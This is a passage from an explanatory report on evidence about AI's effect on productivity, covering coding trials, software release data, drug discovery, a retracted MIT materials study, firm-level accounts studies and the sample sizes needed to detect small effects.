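Cutting one department's costs by a few per cent also saves a firm little. If marketing costs the hundred-person firm $1 million a year, a 10% cut saves $100,000, or 0.5% of its revenue. Survey answers about revenue need more caution, because a marketing manager who reports higher sales has no reason to subtract the sales that a competitor lost.

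Savings from AI could lead most directly to job cuts in customer service. Larger shares of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink the workforce in service operations and supply chain management in the coming year than in any other function. These two functions also topped the list in 2025, when respondents overestimated the coming cuts in every function.

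## What does AI change in software engineering and research?

Software engineers and researchers mostly make things that a firm keeps using, such as a billing system or a new material, whereas an advertisement or an answer to a customer has most of its effect within days. Faster engineering and research could therefore raise productivity more than faster marketing would, but the benefit arrives later and is harder to attribute to AI. Most of the evidence is about coding, where AI has greatly increased the amount of code developers write but has had a much smaller effect on how much software reaches users.

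### Why a gain here could be worth more

Suppose a firm builds 100 units of software a year and replaces each unit after five years, so it always has 500 in use. AI then makes its engineers 20% more productive. After one year the firm has 520 units, 4% more, and it needs five years to reach 600. A marketing team that became 20% more productive would show most of the effect in its next few campaigns. By the time the software firm reaches 600 units, it will also have changed its prices, products and staff, so it will struggle to work out how much of its revenue came from AI.

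That gain is still a one-time rise in the level of output. Better research methods can raise the growth rate, because they speed up all later research. Castellacci borrows the phrase "invention in the method of invention" for this.

Economists disagree about how large the effect could be. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out two models. In the first, by Jones and Tonetti, AI does all the work in one part of the economy at unlimited speed, which multiplies total output by

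(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is that part's share of costs and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another. Software is about 2% of GDP. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. Even unlimited software would add no more than that, because building homes and caring for patients would take as much work as before.

In the second model, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI improves the software and hardware that it runs on. Each advance speeds up the next, and growth can accelerate without limit. But Autor points out that the model assumes there are no bottlenecks. The case for a very large gain therefore depends on research that speeds up further research, not on cheaper software alone.

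### From autocomplete to coding agents

The first widely used AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combines three randomised trials of one such tool, GitHub Copilot, from 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and a company that MIT Sloan describes as an electronics manufacturer gave the tool to a random subset of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed 26% more tasks. Results varied between companies, and the true average increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained most, as in customer service.

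A smaller trial in early 2025 had the opposite result. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already knew. Hackaday (2025) reports that they completed 246 tasks and that the main AI tools were the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

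In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can write and test whole code changes. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

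METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task took.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, so the true saving is 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks and measures a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or 7%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*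 (2026) adjusted METR's data with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a 20% speedup.

The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown is still good evidence that experts can lose time with AI, but it comes from a few experts using early-2025 tools, so it is not a sound basis for judging the agents of late 2026.

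### Feeling faster

Developers in METR's first trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. AI actually slowed them down, so that a task that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. The developers thought the same task would have taken 89 minutes without AI.

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers to make this kind of judgement to estimate time savings across the American economy. If other workers misjudge their time as badly as these developers did, the true savings could be far smaller than the reported 2.2% of hours. However, the developers in the randomised trial had to compare difficult work with unfamiliar alternatives, while someone who uses a chatbot to draft the same report each month has an easier comparison to make.

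*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares developers' survey answers with records of what developers did in their code editors. In the survey, 82.3% said AI had raised their productivity. In the records, monthly characters typed grew by 587 each month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The records support the survey answers only if typing more means producing more, which is doubtful because the tools are meant to reduce typing.

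### More code, but how much more software?

Company records cover far more developers than the trials do. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, by Chen and Stratton, uses data on about 17 million work items from 500 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking engineering teams. The study compares each firm before and after it bought licences for Copilot or Cursor. After the purchase, workers finished more of their tasks within ten days, especially coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company. The share of such tasks in their workload rose by one percentage point, from 54%, so the time saved did not move engineers towards planning or strategy.

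Jellyfish also summarises a wider study by Chen and Stratton of 100,000 engineers at the same number of firms. The study found faster coding and no apparent loss of quality, but no significant increase in the number of features shipped. A firm counted as an adopter once it had a business licence, even if few engineers used the tool, which would make any effect harder to detect. The results cover interactive tools, not agents that work alone.

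*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company as AI agents came into use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. A merged change, or merged pull request, is work that a developer submits and the team adds to the main program, usually after a review. The 802 developers reached the target in the tenth month. Their output rose by about 12% when each began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience.

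Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes were also larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and He and colleagues warn that merged changes are only a proxy for productivity. The company did not choose at random who used AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examine how far the gain extends to released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared the changes in lines of code and in releases, which are packaged versions of a program ready for people to use.

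| AI tools | Lines of code | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +20% |
| All tools together, including agents that work alone | +1,630% | +30% |

The eightfold rise in lines of code cited in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* corresponds to 20% more releases, not the 30% it gives, which comes from a different row. Either way, most of the extra code does not become extra releases, largely because people still have to decide what to build and check the result.

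The matching may not fully isolate the effect of agents, because a developer may adopt one just before starting a large project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. They also compared their autocomplete results with the three-company trial. The 36% increase they found in commits (sets of related changes that developers save together) is within the trial's margin of error for completed tasks. But most of their data come from public projects, so the results may not apply to software that companies build for themselves.

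Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, with a sharp rise in Apple's store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Some of these may be poor, and good ones may need longer to find users. Meanwhile, new apps are competing for the same attention.

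Evidence on how AI affects software quality is mixed. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the research group DORA in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports records from 22,000 developers in which bugs and incidents rose several times faster than individual output. Chen and Stratton found no decline in quality. If AI causes more faults, counts of code and merged changes will exaggerate the productivity gain, because they include the repairs.

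### When code triples and releases do not

A hypothetical software company has ten developers and sells a program to 5,000 subscribers for $100 a month. It publishes one release a month. Before AI, the developers wrote 30,000 lines of code in 100 merged changes of 300 lines each. Every ten changes made one feature.

With AI, they write 90,000 lines. The average merged change grows to 600 lines because AI adds more tests and comments, so they merge 150 changes. Thirty of these fix faults in earlier AI code, and the other 120 produce 12 features.

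| Each month | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30,000 | 90,000 | +200% |
| Merged changes | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Features shipped | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Releases | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |

The chief executive could tell investors that output had tripled in a given month, while the finance chief could tell a survey that AI had not raised revenue per employee in that same month.

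The number of features comes closest to measuring what the developers have achieved here, although features can range from a button to a new payment system. Lines of code are the worst measure, because an engineer who improves a program by replacing 5,000 tangled lines with 500 clear ones reduces the count. The number of releases misses the gain entirely, because the company has chosen to release once a month and each release now contains two more features.

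Revenue stays flat because subscribers pay the same fee however many features they receive. If the extra features bring in 2% more subscribers a year later, revenue will rise by $10,000 a month, but by then the sales team may have hired two people and may attribute the increase to its own work.

The company could also keep shipping ten features a month and employ fewer developers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found signs that firms do this by hiring less. They studied more than 5,400 large firms that already used GitHub's business service. GitHub's sales staff could offer Copilot at these firms' contract reviews, which GitHub had scheduled before it launched Copilot for businesses. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for reasons that had little to do with how well they were doing.

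Among firms whose adoption depended on the timing of the review, Copilot reduced technical hiring by 36%, with a very wide margin of error (3% to 65%), and departures did not change. Software employment was 1.8% higher after adoption, but mainly because growing firms were the ones adopting, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

A 36% cut in technical hiring would still take time to affect a whole firm's results. If a firm normally hires 15% of its technical staff each year, the cut would leave it with about 5% fewer technical staff after a year. Technical workers make up about 12% of employees in the firms studied, so total headcount would be only about 0.6% lower. The study measured hiring, not output, so it doesn't show whether the remaining engineers produced as much as before. Its data end in June 2025.

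### Reports from the companies that build AI

Companies that develop AI often report how much of their own code it writes. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from just over 25% in late 2024.

*Vibe Coding* treats statements like these as measures of adoption, not of effect. A team whose people write 1,000 lines a week can reach a 90% AI share in two ways. AI might add 9,000 lines to the 1,000 they still write, which increases output tenfold, or it might write 900 of the original 1,000, which leaves output unchanged.

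Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are closer to finished work. O'Reilly reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 estimated their productivity gain at 50%, while merged changes per engineer per day had risen by 67%. Unlike in METR's first trial, the engineers' estimate was lower than the increase in activity. The estimate could still be wrong, because an engineer can merge 67% more changes without creating 67% more value.

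Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to produce the merged changes of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, up from 2% a year earlier. Working harder can't explain that much output in a day. But Epoch AI considers the estimates an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

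Companies outside the AI industry have reported gains too. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG connected a purchased AI assistant to its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around 90 minutes a day, close to a fifth of an eight-hour day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not the records, so KPMG may keep more of the benefit than a firm that only buys a standard tool.

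### Evidence from research

Far less is known about AI's effect on research outside software, partly because a payoff is hardest to demonstrate there.

In drug development, the result that matters is an approved medicine, but researchers have to use earlier measures while they wait. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted how many AI-discovered molecules had passed each stage of human testing by the end of 2023. Of 24 molecules, 21 had passed the first stage, which mainly tests safety, a much higher rate than the industry's past average. Only ten had completed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, and four of those had passed, a rate close to the past average.

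Those results suggest that AI helped chemists design safer molecules, but they do not show that it found more effective treatments. With only ten molecules in the second stage, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The study also did not measure research productivity, meaning how much money or labour each success required. The molecules came from AI methods that are now several years old, so newer systems may do better.

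### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one study seemed to provide the missing evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, one group at a time in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

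The paper appeared to trace AI's effect from idea to product, using random assignment inside a real company. Newspapers reported it widely, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it. The two economists later raised concerns with MIT, which reviewed the paper internally. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It did not publish details of the review, citing student privacy.

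The paper's figures therefore can't be used as evidence, including its finding that AI nearly doubled the output of the best scientists and did little for the weakest. That finding had been influential because researchers had found the opposite in customer service. Without it, there is little basis for saying who gains most from AI in a laboratory. The size of any effect on materials scientists is unknown, though the withdrawal doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Forecasts that relied on the paper's 44% figure need another source.

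### Is technical work ahead of customer-facing work?

AI has probably increased the amount of work people get through more in coding than in customer service or online retail. Agents have multiplied the amount of code developers write, and releases have risen by perhaps 30%. By comparison, the AI customer service assistant studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, and most of the sales gains at the online retailer were around 2–3%.

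Much of this difference may come from the age of the tools. The retail trials ended in mid-2024, before the agents that produced the largest increases in code came out. Among tools from 2023 or earlier, it is much less certain that AI helps more with coding, because the 15% gain in customer service is well within the 6–46% range for the three-company coding trial. Newer agents may also have raised output in customer service.

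The studies also measure success at different points. The retailer recorded customer spending, which is close to revenue, whereas most coding studies stop at merged changes or releases. A 2% rise in sales can be worth more to a firm than a 30% rise in releases that few people use. But a retailer's extra sales may come from a competitor, and a useful program can save work for years after a study ends.

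Coding is also unusually well suited to AI. Developers work on computers that record nearly everything they do, and they can run a program within seconds to see whether it works. A chemist may wait weeks for a test result, so gains in coding are a poor guide to gains in the laboratory.

The evidence therefore supports a larger effect on the volume of technical work than of other work, at least in software, but not yet a larger effect on firms' revenue or profit. McKinsey's respondents reported similar effects on revenue in both kinds of work.

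## What do company accounts and official records show?

Company accounts, tax registers and bank records contain figures on sales, staff and costs. Economists can match these records with data on which firms use AI, then compare users with non-users without relying on managers' estimates of what AI has achieved. Firms that use AI are usually more productive, but much of their lead often dates from before they adopted it. The best-known European estimate puts AI's effect on productivity at about 4%, but its data count older kinds of data analysis as AI. The hours workers save suggest an effect closer to 2%, which most of these studies are too small to detect.

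### How the comparison works

Researchers start with a list of firms that use AI, which may come from an official survey, job advertisements or payments to AI companies. They match it to the firms' accounts and estimate an equation such as

ln(Y/L)ᵢₜ = β·AIᵢₜ + α·ln(K/L)ᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + μᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

for each firm i in each year t.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ln(Y/L) | The logarithm of output per worker, ideally value added after removing inflation |
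| AI | 1 if the firm uses AI that year, 0 if it does not |
| β | The difference that goes with AI use; 0.04 means about 4% more output per worker |
| ln(K/L) | The logarithm of capital per worker, with α as its effect on output |
| X | Other characteristics, such as size, age and debt, with effects γ |
| μ | Everything about the firm that stays the same from year to year |
| λ | Whatever affects all firms in a given year, such as a recession |
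| ε | Everything else, including errors in the accounts |

When the equation includes capital per worker (K/L), β is the part of AI's effect that works through total factor productivity (TFP), but if K/L is left out, β also includes any gain from giving each worker more equipment.

The firm term μ matters even more, as an invented example shows:

| Value added per worker | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
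|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | $220,000 | $231,000 | +5% |
| Firms that do not | $200,000 | $206,000 | +3% |

Adopters were 10% ahead of the other firms before any of them had AI, and 12% ahead in the later year. Including μ makes the equation compare each firm with its own past, which gives an effect of about 2% instead of the 12% that the later year alone would suggest. This estimate is correct only if adopters would have grown by 3% without AI, like the other firms. If they had already been growing by 5% a year, AI had no effect.

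Price changes can also distort β. Researchers usually adjust for inflation with an average price index for the industry, which doesn't capture a firm raising its prices faster than its competitors. This could matter for AI, because Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a survey in which firms making significant use of AI expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users. Better products would justify higher prices, but researchers cannot tell from the accounts whether the products improved.

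### A 4% gain in Europe

The 4% estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which matched a yearly European Investment Bank survey to ORBIS, a database of company accounts. The survey covers about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. Firms count as AI users if they report using big data analytics and AI, so a supermarket that forecasts demand from its till records could count. By this definition, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49.

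Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would have mixed AI's effect with the reasons firms adopt it. To avoid this, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector and size group, with similar innovation, investment, management practices and outside finance. They then used the AI adoption rate among those American firms as an instrument, or stand-in, for the European firm's own decision. A good year may lead a Portuguese engineering firm to buy AI, but it cannot change how many American engineering firms have done so.

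For example, European firms whose American counterparts often use AI might have an adoption rate 20 percentage points higher than other firms and be 0.8% more productive. If AI explains the whole 0.8%, the gain per adopter is 0.8 ÷ 0.20, or 4%.

That condition is hard to meet. A European firm matched to well-managed American firms that invest heavily is probably also well managed and invests heavily, which would raise its productivity with or without AI. Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for country, sector, year and several financial measures, which removes some of this difference but perhaps not all. In the example, a productivity advantage of 0.4% unrelated to AI would account for half of the estimated gain.

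They attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, because employment at adopting firms did not fall. But employment could also have held steady if TFP had risen, since either change lets the same staff produce more. If capital explained the entire 4%, the growth equation from the start of this report implies that adopters had about 13% more capital per worker (4 ÷ 0.3). That is a lot to attribute to AI, so some of the gain probably came from other things the firms bought at the same time.

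*AI adoption, productivity and employment* also reports that medium and large firms gained most, that adopters paid higher wages, and that investment in software, data and training helped firms benefit from AI. Small firms may lack the money or staff for these investments.

Other European evidence is mixed. The study that Cyprus Mail describes found no significant overall difference in productivity. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that labour productivity and AI adoption rose together between 2021 and 2025, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. But it compares countries, and a country where more firms adopt AI may also be building faster networks or attracting more foreign investment, which could raise productivity too.

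### Bought AI in France, AI specialists in America

Older studies had better information on how firms used AI. As Castellacci notes, France's official technology survey records whether a firm built or bought its AI. The economists Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli matched this survey to French firms' accounts in a study first released in 2023. AI users were more productive than other firms, but mostly because productive, highly digital firms were more likely to adopt AI. After allowing for this, firms that developed their own AI were still more productive, but those that bought it had no clear advantage.

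Calvino's *A Portrait of AI Adopters Across Countries* combines official data from 11 countries, including France, Germany and Japan. There too, AI users' digital skills, infrastructure and other software seemed to account for much of their lead over other firms. The most encouraging result is the French one for firms that built their own AI, but few firms can do this, and the ones that can have good engineers, who probably improve other things as well.

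In the United States, the economist Tania Babina and three colleagues measured AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who had AI skills, using CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* summarises their finding that AI investment raised firms' growth, mainly through new products, and that large firms gained most. A typical difference in AI hiring (one standard deviation) was associated with about 20% more sales and 18% more employees over the eight years. Sales per employee therefore hardly changed, and the researchers found no clear gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

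The American firms could have gained a lot from AI without becoming more productive. A company that launches a successful product and hires people to make and sell it will grow, but its sales per employee may not change. An investor would care about the growth, but a finance chief could still correctly tell a survey that AI had not raised sales per employee.

This work mostly concerns predictive AI, such as software that forecasts demand or detects fraud. Firms needed their own data and often their own specialists to use it, whereas anyone can subscribe to a chatbot. The gains from today's models could be larger because more staff can use them, but they could also be smaller for each firm because every competitor can buy them too.

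### Small businesses that pay for AI every month

The largest study of recent AI use, the JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026), uses the transactions of about 124,000 American small businesses that bank with Chase. It compares firms that began paying for AI services regularly with firms that tried AI but did not keep using it. These payments probably went mostly to generative AI, since that is what small firms can buy by subscription.

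In *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that regular users gained about $47,000 more revenue in their first year, roughly 4% of the $1.2 million the average user had been earning. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and their profit margins stayed about the same. A larger share of their card spending went to software and digital marketing.

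The gain depended on the firm's age. Between 13 and 18 months after they started paying regularly, firms aged four to seven years were 7.3% ahead of the comparison group, and younger firms were 6.1% ahead. Firms aged eight or more had no significant gain at any point in the 18 months. Chi Mac, one of the researchers, told Lichtenberg that old ways of working may make AI harder to integrate, but the researchers could not test this with the bank data.

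Comparing regular users with other firms that had tried AI is sensible, because both groups were curious enough to pay for it. But whether a firm keeps using AI can depend on how its business is going. For example, two design studios might try the same tool in March. In April, one wins a big contract and keeps the subscription to cope with the work, while the other loses a client and cancels. The first studio's revenue will then grow faster, even if the tool made no difference to either.

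The study also cannot show whether productivity rose, because bank records show revenue but not hours worked. Marketing spending rose too, so some of the $47,000 may have come from competitors, possibly including firms in the comparison group.

### Banks and Danish employers

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) links company filings to Federal Reserve data for 809 American financial institutions. Those that adopted generative AI were generally high performers, but after adoption their return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) fell by an average of 4.28 percentage points relative to a weighted group of similar banks that had not adopted it.

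The paper attributes this fall to the cost of introducing AI, such as specialists and computing, and predicts benefits later. The size of the fall makes that hard to believe. A bank with $1 billion of shareholders' capital and 1,000 employees would earn about $43 million less a year, or $43,000 per employee. That is about 120 times the $357 per employee that the median smaller American firm planned to spend on AI in 2026. The paper's placebo tests found no false effects, but something other than AI spending probably reduced these banks' profits. One possibility is the rise in interest rates from 2022, which hurt some banks much more than others. Return on equity is also a measure of profit rather than productivity.

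*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines Denmark's official technology survey with a register of every monthly wage payment. It compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. Two years after adoption, employment at these firms had fallen 6% further below its earlier trend than employment at non-adopters had, and the gap reached 11% by late 2025.

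The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. They hired less rather than laying people off, especially in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Employment in those occupations was 25% below its trend, compared with 7% in others. This effect is much larger than managers report in surveys, where more than 90% said AI had not changed employment.

An 11% fall in staff would mean 12% more output per worker if these firms' output had stayed on its earlier path, but no productivity gain if output had also fallen by 11%. Bonin and colleagues measured employment and wages but not output, so either is possible. Researchers could find out by adding the same firms' sales from Danish tax records.

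The studies also found different effects by firm size. Aldasoro and colleagues found the largest gains at medium and large European firms, while in Denmark only smaller adopters cut back on hiring. Both findings could be right if large firms used AI to expand and small ones used it to avoid recruiting. But the studies also used different measures of AI and looked at different outcomes.

### Do optimistic managers run more productive firms?

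*AI and Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they talk about productivity on earnings calls, where executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. If managers know what AI is doing for their company, those who are most optimistic about AI should tend to run the more productive firms.

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and his colleagues analysed thousands of reports on companies' financial performance. They found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity, Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). They also analysed millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general, and firms whose staff felt better about AI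 were more productive.

Managers have a strong reason to sound optimistic when investors are listening. If nearly all of them do, their statements will contain little information about which firms are benefiting, and we should expect only a weak relationship between those statements and productivity. The result therefore suggests that managers' confident statements are poor evidence that AI had an effect, but it doesn't show that AI had none.

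Ma concludes that employees' hostility to AI lowers productivity, and blames layoffs for the hostility. In the data, companies that announced more AI investments also announced more job cuts linked to AI. Frightened employees may well avoid a tool that threatens their jobs, but poor company performance could also cause the hostility. A company with falling sales is more likely to cut jobs, and its remaining staff are more likely to complain about AI online. Checking whether employees' views changed before productivity did would help to distinguish these explanations, though bad management might still have caused both changes.

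### What could be mistaken for an effect of AI

Productive firms adopt AI first, which makes its effect look larger than it is. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among younger and more productive firms. Age alone can distort the comparison. Among American small businesses, 6.5% of those founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019. New firms often grow quickly, so comparing all AI users with all other firms partly compares young firms with old ones. The firm term μ removes any constant lead, but not one that was already growing.

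Weak firms may adopt AI for the opposite reason. A publisher that is losing readers may buy AI to cut costs, and if its sales per employee continue to fall, AI appears to have done harm. If the publisher's bad year was temporary, researchers may credit AI with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Including μ doesn't correct either error, because the trouble isn't permanent. Researchers need several years of data from before adoption to see whether the decline had already started.

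Firms also tend to adopt AI alongside other changes, such as a new database, a new manager or better-trained staff. But controlling for these changes can remove part of AI's effect too, for example if a firm bought the database to use AI.

The studies deal with different parts of this problem:

| Study | What its design helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | A firm's own good or bad years, by using American adoption rates | Other investment; depth of use; which kind of AI |
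| Calvino and Fontanelli | Earlier productivity and other digital technology; built or bought AI | Temporary trouble; generative AI |
| Babina and colleagues | Depth, through the share of AI specialists; selection, by using firms' links to universities that trained them | Generative AI; staff who use AI without being specialists |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Interest in AI, since both groups had tried it; regular rather than one-off use | Growth that leads firms to keep paying; other investment; staff numbers |
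| *The Innovation Tax* | Earlier differences in profitability; generative AI | Other changes at the same time; depth |
| Bonin and colleagues | Each firm's earlier employment path | New problems around the time of adoption; output |

Of these studies, the one that best accounts for the possibility that firms adopt AI when they are temporarily doing well also measures AI most loosely. The strongest evidence on current AI does not include output per worker.

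A yes-or-no measure is a problem of its own. In the model set out in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, the productivity of an adopter rises by

δ(u) × h(t − a)

where u is how intensively it uses AI and δ(u) is the eventual gain at that intensity. The function h rises from 0 to 1 with the time since the adoption year a. An insurer whose eventual gain is 5%, but which is a fifth of the way there, has gained 1%. If four other adopters barely use AI and gain nothing, the five have an average gain of 0.2%, and that average is all a yes-or-no measure can estimate.

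Louis Agyekum's paper proposes measuring each firm's *exposure* instead, based on how much of its payroll went to jobs that generative AI could help with. If a firm paid 60% of its wages to accountants, whose jobs score 0.7 on this measure, and 40% to warehouse staff, whose jobs score 0.1, its exposure would be 0.46. Agyekum would then compare how productivity changed after November 2022 at firms with high and low exposure in the same industry. The payroll data would come from 2019–2021, before ChatGPT existed, so firms could not have chosen those staff because of how well it later worked.

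This method accounts for the possibility that firms adopt AI because they are doing well or badly. But exposed firms may also have benefited from other changes, such as higher demand for digital services after the pandemic. So far Agyekum has tested the method only on artificial data for 20,000 firms, where it recovered the effects built into the data. The next step is to use it on Canadian business records.

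### How many firms does it take to see a 2% effect?

Even a perfect comparison can miss a small effect if it includes too few firms. When log productivity has a standard deviation of 0.6, a firm one standard deviation above average produces 82% more per worker than the average firm, and a firm one standard deviation below produces 45% less. A 2% effect is much smaller than these differences.

The number of firms needed in each of two equal groups is

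n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d the effect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. With σ = 0.6 and d = 0.02, n is about 14,100, so the study needs about 28,000 firms altogether. Halving the effect quadruples the number. For the 1.4% gain that executives expect over the next three years, each group would need about 28,800 firms.

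Following the same firms over time greatly reduces the number of firms a study needs, because a productive firm usually stays productive. If the correlation between a firm's log productivity before and after adoption is r, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times the variance in a single year. With r = 0.9 this factor is 0.2, and the study needs only 2,800 firms in each group. If r is only 0.5, the factor is 1 and the study needs as many firms as it would with a single year of data.

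Errors in recording AI use raise the required number of firms again. Unofficial chatbot use makes such errors likely. If a fifth of the recorded users don't use AI and a fifth of the recorded non-users do, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one, from 2% to 1.2%. The required number of firms then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6², or about 2.8.

| Design, for a true effect of 2% | Firms needed in each group |
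|---|---|
| One year, AI use recorded correctly | 14,100 |
| One year, a fifth of each group recorded wrongly | 39,200 |
| Same firms before and after, recorded correctly | 2,800 |
| Same firms before and after, a fifth recorded wrongly | 7,800 |
| Same firms before and after, comparing high and low exposure | 70,600 |

The last row assumes that firms with high exposure adopt AI 20 percentage points more often than firms with low exposure. A 2% gain per adopter then makes only a 0.4% difference between the groups, and detecting that takes 25 times as many firms as detecting a 2% difference. Using an instrument such as the American adoption rates has the same drawback. Avoiding direct comparisons between adopters and non-adopters reduces bias but requires far more data.

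Controlling for industry and size would lower all these numbers, because industry and size explain some of the differences between firms. Even so, the study of S&P 500 filings covered only 510 companies, too few to have much chance of detecting a 2% effect.

Statistically significant estimates from small samples can also be too large. In a single year's data on 12,000 firms, of which 3,600 use AI, an estimate has to exceed about 2.3% to be significant. If the true effect were 2%, the study would detect it less than 40% of the time, and each of those estimates would be too high. Aldasoro and colleagues had several years of data and better controls than in this example, but their instrument makes the estimate less precise. The true European effect could therefore easily be below 4%.

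### No effect, a small one, or one too small to see?

AI in general most likely raises labour productivity slightly, probably by no more than a few per cent for the average adopter, with the gains concentrated in larger firms or those that build their own systems. Castellacci's review of the field also describes the average effects as positive but limited. An average gain of 10% would be easy to detect in samples of thousands of firms, unless the adopters were otherwise doing unusually badly.

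Company accounts and official records don't yet show whether generative AI raises productivity. Young American businesses that regularly pay for it bring in more revenue, and small Danish adopters hire fewer people. Nobody has shown that both happen at the same firms, which would mean a large productivity gain. Most findings of "no significant effect" are compatible with a gain of 2%, which is about what we would expect from workers' own estimates of the time they save.

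The data to detect such a gain may already exist. About 117,000 American businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, and 18% of them used AI. If researchers matched those answers to tax records, and productivity varied by the same amount among these businesses, they could detect a gain of about 1.3% with a single year of data. They would still have to show that AI caused it, because a larger sample doesn't correct for productive firms adopting AI first.

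## Why does time saved with AI often fail to raise a firm's output?

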